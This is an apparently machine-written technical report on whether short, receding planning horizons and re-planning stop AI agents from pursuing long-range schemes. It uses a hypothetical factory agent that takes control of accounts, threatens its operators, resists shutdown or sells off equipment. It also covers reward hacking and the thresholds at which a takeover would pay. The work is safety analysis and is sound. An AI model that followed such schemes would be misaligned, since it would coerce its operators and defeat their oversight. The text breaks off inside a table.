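# Short planning horizons and constant re-planning as safeguards against long-range schemes by AI agents

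## What planning horizons and long-range schemes are

An AI agent with an ordinary job may find illegitimate ways of doing it, and some of those ways take time. Suppose a company tells an agent to run a factory and scores it on each day's output. The agent could order parts, schedule shifts and keep the machines in repair. It could also let output fall for some weeks while it takes control of the passwords and supplier accounts and makes itself the only one who knows how to run the machines. It could then threaten to shut down the plant unless its operators meet its demands. Output after that might be enormous. If the agent counts that later output when it decides what to do today, the gain would outweigh the weeks of low output.

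This case is hypothetical, but Holtman (2021) works through a closely related one in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. An agent rewarded for making paperclips may consider threatening to kill people unless they help. It projects that the threat will work better if it first blocks access to its stop button.

One proposed safeguard is to have the agent plan only a short way ahead, take one step, and then plan again from scratch in its new situation. Such an agent should never complete an elaborate scheme whose payoff is distant or depends on threats it would have to carry out later.

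The short horizon and the re-planning have different origins. Holtman proposes the short horizon as a safety feature, in a short-time-horizon agent that looks N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. Re-planning after each step is an old routine in control engineering, where it was not intended to prevent schemes.

### Agents, policies and plans

Holtman defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that people program to achieve specific goals using its sensors and actuators. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A reward is a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The planning horizon is the number of steps included in that total.

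The simplest plan is a list of actions to take in order. A contingent plan has branches. For example, an agent might plan to ask for more floor space, then carry on if the others agree and do harm if they refuse. A contingent plan that covers every state that could come up is a policy. Threats have this branching form because they attach harm to a case that the threatener hopes to avoid. In this report, a long-range scheme is a course of action that gives up reward now, or prepares conditional moves of this kind, for a gain many steps later.

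Control engineers also distinguish between lists and policies. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) separates a control sequence, computed for one starting state, from a control law, which covers all starting states. When nothing is uncertain, the first action of the best sequence is also the action that the best law prescribes for that state. Disturbances and model errors break this equivalence. In the factory example, a planner that searches only over fixed lists cannot represent "if the operators refuse", although it might still issue a threat if its model predicts that they will give in. Holtman's agents search over policies, so they can represent both the refusal and the response to it, provided both fall inside the horizon.

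### Kinds of horizon

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* introduces the planning horizon with the example of a dog. A dog that hears its name turns around and runs for a reward a few moments away, but it plausibly does nothing for a goal some months away, whereas people work now to get a holiday next year. The textbook then classifies agents by their planning horizon, or how far ahead they look. Some do not consider the future at all. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor who has time for one test and then one treatment. A planner that looks only one stage ahead is "greedy or myopic". An indefinite-horizon planner looks a finite distance ahead but does not know that distance beforehand. For example, an agent that must reach a place plans only until it arrives, and does not consider what it will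 do there. An infinite-horizon planner expects to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over, whose job is never finished.

A finite horizon can be fixed or receding. An agent with a fixed deadline counts rewards only up to a set date, so its horizon shrinks as that date approaches. On a thirty-day contract, it looks thirty days ahead on the first morning and one day ahead on the last. With a receding horizon, the end of the window moves forward one step whenever the agent does, so an agent with a thirty-day window always looks exactly thirty days ahead, even if it runs for years. The safeguard uses a receding horizon because the factory has no set end date.

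There is also a softer way to make an agent care less about the future, which is to discount it. A single formula of Holtman's holds both devices:

U = E[ Σ γᵗ · Rₜ ], with the sum running from t = l to t = h.

Here U is the quantity the agent maximises, E is the expected value, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and l and h are the first and last steps that count. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ = 1, every step up to h counts in full and later steps don't count at all, which is the hard cut-off. If h is infinite and γ is below 1, all steps count, but each counts less than the one before.

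A large enough delayed reward can outweigh discounting, but it has no effect on an agent whose horizon ends before the reward arrives. In a constructed example, honest work in the factory earns 1 point a day, while the takeover earns nothing for thirty days and a higher daily rate ever after. One agent has an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, and another counts only the first ten days, with no discounting. Both value honest work at 10 points. If the takeover yields 20 points a day, the discounting agent values it at about 8.5 points and keeps working. At 30 points a day, the value rises to about 12.7, and the agent starts on the takeover. The agent with the cut-off values the takeover at zero however many points a day it yields, because they all arrive after day ten.

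The cut-off is more lenient than discounting in one respect, because it gives full weight to the last day inside the window. With a 31-day window, an agent would prefer a single reward of 40 points on day 31 to a month of honest work, while the discounting agent would value that reward at under 2 points.

All of these horizons are counted in steps, and a step has no fixed duration. Ten steps give an agent time to move an arm if each lasts a quarter of a second, or to exchange many messages if each lasts a day. Anyone who proposes a horizon of N steps as a safeguard should therefore state how long a step is and how much the agent can do in one.

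### The receding-horizon loop

Control engineers call the routine model predictive control, or receding-horizon control. Żak (2009) compares the controller to the driver of a car, who predicts where the car will go from its present state and the position of the steering wheel. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out the basic loop, which in words runs as follows:

1. Measure the present state of the system.
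2. Use a model to predict where sequences of N actions would lead, and find the sequence with the lowest total cost.
3. Carry out the first action of that sequence and drop the rest.
4. Measure the new state and return to step 2, with the window now one step further on.

Engineers minimise a cost where AI researchers maximise a reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes the same loop in terms of reward. The agent finds the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the window, takes the first action, and re-plans from the new state.

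An example from Rawlings and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. The state is a single number, x, which the controller can raise or lower by at most 1 at each step. The penalty grows with the square of x and the square of the move, so the controller tries to bring x to zero without large moves. It plans two steps ahead. From x = 10, it plans to lower x by 1 twice, makes only the first move, and plans again from 9. It keeps lowering x by 1 until x is near zero, then covers three fifths of the remaining distance at each step. After nine steps, x is 1. The controller got that far while planning only two steps ahead because the benefit of each move outweighed its penalty within two steps. A short-horizon agent can therefore carry out long projects when the gains arrive along the way. In the factory takeover, by contrast, output has to fall for weeks before it rises.

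The method's history explains its short horizon. Grüne traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi; others reinvented it several times that decade, but computers were too slow for it to have much effect. It succeeded in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes change slowly enough for a computer to finish its calculations between one action and the next. According to Rawlings and colleagues, engineers would like to solve the infinite-horizon problem, since that gives the best behaviour. They can't do so in the general case, so they shorten the horizon until the computer can solve the problem in time. They measure and plan again because the world does not follow the model exactly, and a sequence of actions planned in advance would drift off course.

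Neither reason has to do with restraining the controller's goals. Engineers try to recover some of the foresight they have given up, often by adding a penalty on the final state of the window that stands in for everything after it. Grüne presents it as a desirable result that performance approaches the infinite-horizon optimum as N grows. The safeguard instead keeps the horizon short even where a longer one would be feasible and would score better. The long industrial record of model predictive control is evidence that the loop works, but not that it makes a capable agent safe, since that question did not arise for controllers of distillation columns.

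AI researchers now run the loop on models that a neural network has learned from data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) does this with a robot arm and gripper. The researchers first trained a network on a large body of video, then trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how a given movement will change the scene. Given a picture of the goal, the system samples many sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those whose predicted outcome most resembles the picture. It then samples again around the best ones, and repeats this several times. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. On arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, the system brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tasks that the paper plots, with no single movement longer than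 about 13 centimetres.

Work from autumn 2026 keeps the same structure. *LePlanner* (2026) replaces the heavy sampling with a network that proposes a plan and refines it a fixed number of times, but it still executes only one block of actions before planning again. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) discards its whole search between rounds so that model errors do not accumulate. Many other controllers save computing time by starting each search from the previous solution, shifted by one step. "Planning afresh" therefore covers a range of practices, some of which keep part of the old plan.

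### What a long-range scheme requires of an agent

To take over the factory, the agent needs some ability to plan, an objective that extends beyond the present, a good enough model of its operators to find where they are vulnerable, and a plan with a fair chance of success. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more exact list of what must hold before an AI system seeks power in ways its makers did not intend. He sorts these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives, treats each as a possible point of intervention, and names myopia among them. The table applies his conditions to the factory and to the safeguard.

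| Condition | In the factory | Does the safeguard remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The agent can search over plans and choose between them | No |
| Planning-driven behaviour | Its actions come out of that search | No |
| Adequate execution coherence | It keeps to the takeover for weeks | Perhaps, through re-planning |
| Consideration of rogue options | It understands its operators well enough to see the leverage | No, for options inside the window |
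| Consequentialism | It cares about an outcome, here output | No |
| Adequate time horizon | Output after the takeover counts today | Yes, if the takeover outlasts the window |
| Incentives that favour going rogue | The takeover looks better than honest work, risks included | Only where the gain falls outside the window |

The safeguard directly targets the time-horizon condition. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. It might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computing power, but it might not have time. The agent's concern has to extend far enough into the future for it to both gain the power and use it. He expects the most worrying kinds of power-seeking to require a decent amount of patience, and by long horizons he means something like more than a month.

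A cut-off also changes the agent's incentives, though unevenly. Carlsmith breaks the choice to go rogue into four attitudes: how content the agent is with its best honest option, how much it values the power it would win, how much it dislikes what it must do on the way, and how much it dislikes the prospect of trying and failing. In a long scheme, the unpleasant steps come early, inside the window, and the power arrives after the window has closed. The agent's dislikes therefore still count against the scheme, but the power counts for nothing. If the scheme is short enough to win the power inside the window, the power counts in full.

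Execution coherence is harder to assess. Carlsmith uses the term to mean that an agent's later behaviour is consistent enough to carry out the plan, and he notes that people often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day. Re-planning lets the agent abandon its plan at every step but gives it no reason to do so. If the agent still wants the same things and has learned nothing new, it may well choose the same plan again. The effect therefore depends on whether the agent later prefers a different continuation, a condition that economists call time inconsistency.

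The table's one clear "yes" also has a limit, which Carlsmith himself acknowledges. How long a horizon power-seeking needs depends on how fast the agent can get power and use it. A human manager who wants a hold over a factory might need weeks. A system that can read every contract and write to every supplier within an hour may need much less, and it can use any slack in its schedule, meaning time or capacity left over from its assigned work, to seek power.

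## Which schemes a short planning horizon rules out

At each step t, an agent with a planning horizon of N takes the first action of the plan that maximises

E[ R(t) + R(t+1) + … + R(t+N−1) ].

The sum stops at step t+N−1, so the horizon rules out any scheme in which the agent gives up reward now and gets it back only after that step.

### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

Holtman builds this limit into an agent by deliberately giving it a false picture of the future. He describes his agents with two models. The learning world is where the agent acts and gathers observations. The planning world is a projection that the agent constructs at every step from its present state and what it has learned, and uses to find the best action. An ordinary planner makes this projection as accurate as it can, but the short-time-horizon agent projects a world that stops after N steps, even though the agent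 itself will go on acting indefinitely.

The agent learns from the same observations as the ordinary planner, so its model of the factory may be good enough to predict that a takeover would bring it reward in a month, but that prediction doesn't enter the total.

Holtman claims, without proof or experiment, that the design has three benefits. The first is that the agent never starts a plan to build new capabilities that would become useful only after more than N steps. He expects this to make oversight easier, because an overseer (the person or system that judges the agent's actions) has fewer possible purposes to consider. If a factory agent with a ten-day window starts stockpiling spare parts, the overseer can ask how they would be useful within ten days.

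The second benefit is that the designers of the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step, need not get everything right about the far future. Suppose they reward output and forget to specify what should happen if the plant grows until it covers the whole valley, which would take years. An agent that plans ten days ahead does not steer towards that outcome, so the omission does no immediate harm. The qualifier "immediate" is Holtman's, and it matters because the ten-day window moves forward with time. If the plant grows that large through ordinary business, the omission starts to affect the agent's choices once the event is ten days away. The short horizon gives the designers more time to make the correction that the reward function still needs.

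Third, Holtman expects a short horizon to be a weakness that people could exploit if they ever had to fight the agent. He gives no example, but suppose operators need thirty days to install an independent power cut-off. If being cut off would reduce its reward, an agent that plans ten days ahead has no reason to interfere until about day twenty, and an effective defence may take longer than the remaining ten days. A competitor could exploit the same weakness to sabotage an honest agent.

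### How short the horizon must be

Holtman's first benefit depends on the size of a reward as well as how long it takes to arrive. In a constructed example, ordinary work earns 1 point a step, while a scheme earns nothing for four steps of preparation and then 10 points a step for as long as it runs. Over a window of N steps, ordinary work yields N points and the scheme yields 10(N−4), provided N is at least 4. With N = 4, the agent keeps working, for 4 points rather than 0, but with N = 5 it begins the scheme, for 10 points rather than 5.

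If the prize is reduced to 1.2 points a step, the scheme scores more only if 1.2(N−4) exceeds N. The two are equal at N = 24, and at N = 25 the scheme scores 25.2 against 25. A twenty-step window therefore rules out the scheme at this prize but not at the larger one, although both take four steps to prepare.

More generally, if the preparation takes k steps and the prize yields b points a step, where b is greater than 1, the scheme scores higher when N is greater than k·b/(b−1). The table gives the shortest horizon at which the agent would start the scheme.

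| Prize per step | Four steps of preparation | Thirty steps of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 5 | 34 |
| 2 | 9 | 61 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 181 |
| 1 or less | Never | Never |

A planning horizon no longer than the preparation a scheme requires rules out the scheme however large the prize, as long as the preparation earns nothing and the agent starts from the beginning. A longer horizon rules it out only if the prize is modest, and whoever sets the horizon will rarely know how much an illegitimate opportunity is worth to the agent. They may not know how long the preparation takes either, and that can change. If a more capable version of the agent can prepare in four steps instead of thirty, a thirty-step horizon that used to rule out the scheme for any prize no longer rules it out for a prize of 1.2.

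These figures assume a prize that provides a continuing benefit, so the agent loses some of that benefit with every step of delay. If the prize is one-off, re-planning may lead the agent to keep postponing the preparation.

They also assume that no preparation has been done yet. The agent with N = 4 would never begin the scheme for 10 points a step. But if one step of preparation is already complete, only three remain, and the last step of its planning window would earn 10 points from the scheme. That is more than the 4 points it would get from ordinary work, so it continues the scheme. An agent may have completed some of the preparation for another reason, so its horizon has to be short compared with the preparation that remains.

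### Preparation by accident

Suppose each preparatory step earns the agent 1.1 points instead of nothing. An agent that counts only the present step prefers 1.1 points to 1, so it takes all four preparatory steps, one after another. The prize is then available, and the agent prefers 10 points to 1, so it completes the whole scheme without looking more than one step ahead.

In the factory, this could happen through ordinary efficiency improvements. Moving each supplier account under the agent's sole control might speed up ordering and raise that day's output a little. After enough of these changes, nobody else can run the plant. Even an agent that plans only one day ahead then has a reason to threaten to stop deliveries, if the threat would raise output that same day.

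In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) identify this gap in their own method, which trains an agent on near-term reward while an overseer judges each action's longer-term usefulness. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want by taking several actions, with earlier ones setting up later ones. They point out that an agent that looks M steps ahead could still complete a hack longer than M steps if the set-up also scores well within M steps. The agent would find the set-up "by accident" and then have to plan only the remaining steps. They therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that short-sighted optimisation excludes any particular class of hacks.

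They still think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate search. They argue that long-term hacks that look good but are undesirable are hard to find in the real world, and that a short-sighted agent seems "highly unlikely" to come across one and exploit it without explicit planning.

The claim that a short planning horizon rules out long-range schemes is an empirical judgement, and it is more convincing for some schemes than for others. If a scheme needs a long, specific series of odd actions, the agent would complete it only if each action happened to be its best short-term choice. With a one-in-ten chance at each of four independent steps, that would happen about once in ten thousand tries. The argument is weaker when the preparation consists of acquiring things useful for almost any job, such as money, access rights, spare computing power and the trust of colleagues. An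 agent that is good at its work will tend to acquire these because they help in the short term. The steps are then no longer independent, and the odds of completing them all could be far higher.

Shortening the horizon further does not reliably close the gap. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step decision problem in which an agent that counts reward over one step ends with a total of 91, while one that counts two steps ends with −91. The second agent sees a better medium-term path but misses the loss beyond it. They use the example to show that a longer horizon does not always earn more reward. It also means we cannot assume that outcomes change steadily with the length of the horizon.

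### Estimates of what lies beyond the window

The safeguard can also fail because its designers put the distant future back in. Many short-horizon planners add a terminal value, an estimate of everything that would follow after the last step of the plan:

E[ R(t) + … + R(t+N−1) + V(s) ],

where s is the state at the end of the window and V(s) is the estimated value of being there.

There are good engineering reasons to add a terminal value. A controller that plans a car's next three seconds, and ignores everything after that, has no reason to slow down for a bend it will reach in the fourth. The car may reach the end of the planning window too fast for any later plan to get it safely around the bend. A terminal value marks that state as bad. Game-playing programs need one because a chess game usually ends far beyond the moves they can search. If they counted only results inside the search,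 most moves would look equally good, so they score the positions at which the search stops. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a trained neural network for part of this estimate.

An accurate terminal value can completely remove the protection a short horizon gives. The earlier scheme pays nothing for four steps and then 10 points a step. Suppose the whole job lasts thirty steps, and the agent plans only one step ahead but has an exact estimate of the best total it could earn afterwards. If it starts preparing now, it gets 0 for this step and can expect 260 from the rest. If it works for one more step, it gets 1 and then at most 250 from starting the scheme a step late, for a total of 251. It therefore starts preparing at once, as an agent with a thirty-step horizon would.

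Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that optimises a single step behaves optimally over the full horizon if the estimate added to the immediate reward is the true value of continuing optimally. They welcome this result because a short-sighted agent need not perform badly if someone supplies it with good foresight. But it is also a problem for the safeguard, because an agent with a nominal horizon of one step can still pursue schemes of any length.

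The agent's choice depends on whose future behaviour V estimates. Suppose V comes from records of honest workers, who never carry out the scheme. The estimate for the remaining twenty-nine steps is then 29 points whether the agent prepares or works at the first step. Working is worth 30 in total and preparing is worth 29, so the agent works. In cases like this, where the estimate is based on an expert's policy, a second theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that the agent does at least as well as the expert. They describe the gain as a one-step improvement on the expert's policy.

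The protection weakens if the agent updates the estimate from its own planning. In value iteration, the computer repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Farquhar and colleagues note that M rounds of this are equivalent to planning with a horizon of M steps. Each round carries the value of a distant reward back one step, until it reaches the state where the agent must choose. The effective horizon of an agent that always plans one step ahead can therefore lengthen as it learns, and an inspector who checked only the planner's setting would not notice.

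A terminal value can also be hidden in the reward. If the company scored its factory agent on each day's share price instead of each day's output, a one-day agent would have an incentive to increase profits years away, because investors' forecasts of those profits affect that day's price. Anyone who relies on an N-step horizon therefore has to check what the reward and any terminal value measure, as well as N.

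### Patience and the incentive to take control

A separate body of theory is about when agents with many different goals would want power. Most of it uses discounting instead of a cut-off, so its results concern patience, meaning the weight an agent gives to later rewards, as measured by the discount factor γ.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. The paper defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state gives a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end with one state can expect 1/2 per step. In a room with two states, it can expect 2/3 because it can settle in whichever gives the higher reward, so it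 has more power there.

At γ = 0, where the agent counts only the next reward, this tendency disappears in the paper's own example. The agent can go left, go right or enter a dead end that it can never leave, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left plus further options. The agent compares only the three states that these moves lead to, so if all rewards come from the same random distribution, each move is equally likely to look best. The extra options on the right matter only if the agent gives weight to later rewards.

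The impatient agent in this example still goes to the option-rich side about a third of the time, so impatience does not ensure that an agent avoids power. The assumption of random rewards also makes the safeguard look more effective than it would be in a real job, where useful resources often bring immediate rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises the possibility that greedier policies might tend to gather short-term power, while far-sighted ones gather long-term power. In the factory, short-term power might be a password that works today, and long-term power might be a controlling share in the suppliers.

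Discounting also differs from a cut-off when two actions give the same immediate reward. If γ is even slightly above zero, later rewards break the tie, so the agent prepares for a distant reward whenever doing so doesn't reduce its immediate reward. A cut-off excludes those later rewards, so the agent chooses by whatever arbitrary rule it uses for ties.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about dangerous behaviour from these theorems, however patient the agent is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates them in a form that holds for every discount factor below 1: across rearrangements of the rewards, at least as many cases favour the move that leaves more options as favour the move that leaves fewer. A tie satisfies this condition, so the result holds for the one-step agent even though it has no preference for power. Turner and colleagues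 conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they limit this conjecture to discount factors close to 1.

Thorstad objects that even this conjecture does not follow. Avoiding shutdown is far less drastic than disempowering people, and a count of possible reward functions is little evidence of which one a particular agent has. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave once it enters. By the same counting argument, most agents should choose to enter the network. If that prediction seems absurd, it casts doubt on the original argument about shutdown too. His objections suggest that the danger the safeguard is meant to address is smaller, but they give no reason to think that a short horizon removes the danger that remains.

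Other formal work does not model patience. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and expects it to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. His agents care about the final outcome of a finite series of choices, however many choices come before it, so the model cannot show what a shorter horizon would change. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press. A short-horizon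 agent may have no such preference if shutdown takes effect after its planning window closes, but the theorem still applies if shutdown would reduce its reward within the window.

The most explicit link between patience and takeover is in a model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An agent earns a reward r at each step, and at each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can instead "confront" them, which means seizing control permanently. Confrontation has a one-off cost C and also uses up that step's reward, but afterwards the agent earns r for ever with no risk of shutdown. The two options are worth:

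- r / (1 − γ(1−p)) if the agent never confronts;
- −C + γr / (1−γ) if it confronts at once.

If the penalty for confrontation, C, is zero, an agent gains more by confronting than by not confronting when its discount factor γ exceeds (1−√p)/(1−p), where p is the chance of shutdown at each step. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold is about 0.91. Saklakov also calculates that an agent with γ = 0.99 facing the same risk would accept a penalty of up to 48.75 steps' reward to take over. At γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is about 3.7 steps. An agent with γ = 0.5 does not confront even when there is no penalty and the risk of shutdown is 50 per cent at every step.

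The apparent support these results give the safeguard depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Takeover in the model is a single action that needs no preparation and always succeeds. It delays reward by only one step, and the threshold for a costless takeover comes entirely from the reward lost on that step. If the agent could keep earning while it took control, a costless takeover would be worth r/(1−γ), which is more than cooperation for any γ above zero. The model thus assumes from the start that an agent with no patience will cooperate, because taking over means losing immediate reward. An agent that gained reward on the same step as its takeover would behave differently.

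Citing Turner and colleagues, Saklakov also claims that a misaligned agent would remove the threat of shutdown under almost all reward functions. Their theorems support only "most", in the weak sense that Thorstad spells out, and Saklakov's own thresholds make the impatient agent an exception. The model also assumes a fixed probability of shutdown, so it can't represent overseers who act sooner because they see the agent preparing. Real overseers probably would, and that could make a takeover fail.

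The model discounts later rewards instead of cutting them off, but the same set-up can be worked out for an agent that counts N steps in full and nothing after them. Suppose confrontation loses the agent only the reward of the step it uses up. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth slightly more when N is 14, and confrontation is worth more when N is 15 or above. If confrontation also loses the agent a further ten steps' reward, this threshold rises to 52. Without that extra loss, raising the risk of shutdown to 10 per cent lowers the threshold from 15 to 6. In this model, overseers who are quicker to shut the agent down would therefore also have to give it a shorter window to keep cooperation the better choice.

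## What re-planning at every step adds

Re-planning gives an agent a chance, at every step, to drop the plan it had chosen. Many agents will never take that chance.

### When re-planning changes nothing

Suppose an agent on a thirty-day contract finds the plan with the highest total reward, carries out the first day, and then plans again for the remaining twenty-nine. It will either keep the rest of its original plan or switch to one that scores exactly the same. If a better plan existed for those twenty-nine days, the agent could have combined it with the same first day to get a better thirty-day plan, but the original was already the best.

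The mathematician Richard Bellman named this the principle of optimality in the 1950s. Wherever the first step of an optimal plan leads, the rest of the plan is optimal from there. For an agent with a fixed deadline,

Vₙ(s) = max E[ R + Vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where Vₙ(s) is the best expected total from state s with n steps left, R is the reward for the present step, s′ is the next state, and the agent takes the maximum over its possible actions. An exponential discounter, with its constant factor γ, has no deadline to count down, so its equation is V(s) = max E[ R + γV(s′) ]. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends such equations to any discount weights that belong to fixed time steps and have a finite sum.

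Chance events don't change the result, because when a case covered by a contingent plan comes up, the agent does what it had already planned to do. Re-planning changes its behaviour only if it learns something its model left out, which is why control engineers re-plan.

Re-planning is therefore no safeguard against agents with consistent preferences. In the earlier factory takeover example, a discounting agent with γ = 0.9 valued the takeover at about 12.7 points and honest work at 10. After one day of preparation, the takeover is a day closer and worth about 14.1, while honest work is still worth 10. If the agent reconsiders its plan every morning, it has a stronger reason to continue each time.

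### Why a moving horizon changes the plan

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it when everything turns out as expected. He concluded that people generally won't, because of how they weight the future. A person might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if the weight they give the champagne depends on how far away the date is, that weight will change as it gets closer.

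Strotz showed that when the weight a person gives to a future date depends only on how far away it is, their plans stay consistent only if they discount at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a 1956 decision about how to divide spending between the two years still looks right a year later.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to agents whose discounting may change with age. They proved that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those same steps at the start. An agent with a fixed deadline meets this condition. If it cares about everything up to Friday and nothing after, Thursday counts in full whether it plans on Monday or on Wednesday.

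An agent that re-plans every day with a moving three-day horizon can reject its old plan without having learned anything new. On Monday, it gives Wednesday a weight of 1 and Thursday a weight of 0. On Tuesday, it gives both days a weight of 1. Its priorities have changed, because multiplying Monday's weights by a constant can't produce Tuesday's. In terms of Bellman's equation, Monday's plan is the best one if the agent plans for two days on Tuesday and one day on Wednesday. But on Tuesday the agent plans for three days again, so it solves a different problem from the one it solved on Monday.

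### A harmful act that is always postponed

In a constructed example, the factory agent earns 1 point for each day's work. It could also strip out the machines and sell them for parts, which would earn 5 points once and end all later reward. Its horizon is three days, so on the first morning it has these options:

| Plan | Reward over three days |
|---|---|
| Sell today | 5 |
| Work today, sell tomorrow | 1 + 5 = 6 |
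| Work for two days, sell on the third | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| Work all three days | 3 |

The agent plans to sell the machines on the third day, so today it works. The next morning its planning window has moved forward by a day and the options have the same values as before, so it again plans to sell in two days and works. This repeats every day, so the agent never sells the machines, even though it always plans to.

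With a fixed deadline at the end of the third day, the agent starts with the same plan and carries it out. On the second morning it can get 5 by selling or 6 by waiting, so it waits. On the third it can get 5 by selling or 1 by working, so it sells. On a thirty-day contract it would work for twenty-nine days and sell on the last.

An exponential discounter with no deadline doesn't postpone the sale either. It values working forever at 1/(1−γ), which is more than 5 if γ is above 0.8. In that case it never plans to sell, and if γ is below 0.8 it sells on the first day. Only the agent with the moving window keeps planning a harmful act that it never commits.

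Lattimore and Hutter describe the same mechanism as a fault. In their example, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. A discounting agent eventually stops, at the third step if γ = 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter call the endless delay an example of the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can produce, and they recommend avoiding inconsistent discounting altogether. Those who propose re-planning as a safeguard hope the same fault will make an agent keep putting off something harmful.

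How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and seldom seem to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games have rewards arranged this way. They also prove that an agent loses little through inconsistency if its weights change little from one step to the next. An agent that discounts steadily and cuts off only the distant future, where the weights are already tiny, is therefore nearly consistent, and re-planning will rarely change what it does.

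### What the postponement depends on

The agent waits because another day's work adds a point and selling the machines will still be worth 5 points tomorrow. It would keep putting off the sale however much the machines were worth, even 1,000 points, as long as that value didn't fall.

The agent sells at once if waiting a day would lose the agent more than a day's work is worth, for example because the price of the parts is falling by 2 points a day. It also sells at once if it discounts by more than a fifth per day within its window, since 5 points tomorrow are then worth less than 4 today. On a day when there is no work left to do, waiting adds nothing.

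The agent may also risk losing its opportunity by waiting. Suppose that after each day there is some chance that the operators bolt down the machines, leaving the agent to carry on working. With a prize of 5 points and a three-day window, the agent sells immediately if that chance is above one in three. With a prize of 100 points, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough, because the agent could lose far more by waiting. The postponement is therefore least reliable for the acts an agent would gain most from, and it is even less reliable when operators close loopholes quickly.

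Re-planning also doesn't stop schemes with a continuing payoff. The earlier scheme takes four steps of preparation and then pays 10 points a step. An agent with a five-step window starts it because the window includes one paying step, worth 10 points. After one step of preparation, the new window includes two paying steps, so the scheme is worth 20 points and the agent has more reason to continue.

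Whether re-planning prevents the sale also depends on how the planner works. An agent that carries out its whole three-day plan before planning again will sell the machines on the third day. One that starts each search from yesterday's plan, shifted forward by a day, may do the same. On the second morning, the shifted plan is to work today and sell tomorrow, for 6 points. The better plan is to work today and tomorrow and sell on the day after, for 7. If the search changes one action at a time and accepts only improvements, it can fail to find that plan, because cancelling tomorrow's sale without scheduling another lowers the total to 3. In that case the agent keeps the old plan and sells.

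The agent also has to be able to tell one day from the next. Holtman's agents follow a single policy at every step, so if the state contains no clock and nothing else changes, the agent can't represent "work twice, then sell". It can only choose between always working, which earns 3 points, and selling whenever the machines are there, which earns 5, so it sells on the first day.

### Agents that foresee their own re-planning

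So far the agent has assumed each morning that it will carry out the plan it has just made. Economists call such a planner naive. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will choose tomorrow, when it plans again with a new window.

Suppose a sophisticated agent predicts that it will keep postponing the sale forever. Waiting would then earn it 3 points from three days' work, while selling today would earn it 5. So it sells today, contrary to its prediction. "Never sell" is therefore an unstable plan, because an agent that expects to follow it scores more by selling.

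To find a stable prediction, we can treat the agent on each day as a separate player who controls only that day's action. Waiting is worth 6 if the agent expects to sell tomorrow and 7 if it expects to sell the day after, and in both cases it waits. If it expects no sale for three days or more, it sells now. In every stable pattern without randomness, the selling days are therefore exactly three days apart and the first is day one, two or three, so a sophisticated agent sells the machines within three days.

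Lattimore and Hutter find the same structure in their own example, where the agent looks two steps ahead. It has exactly two stable policies. The agent would stop at any odd-numbered step under one and at any even-numbered step under the other. They prove that at least one stable policy exists in every environment that meets their general assumptions, but they find surprisingly little research on how an agent would choose between several. A known end date can determine which policy the agent follows. If the factory closes after day 30, the agent would sell on day 30 if the machines were still there, and counting back in threes gives day 3 as the day it actually sells. If the factory closes after day 31, the same reasoning gives day 1.

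The result also depends on the length of the horizon, and a shorter one isn't always safer:

| Horizon | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
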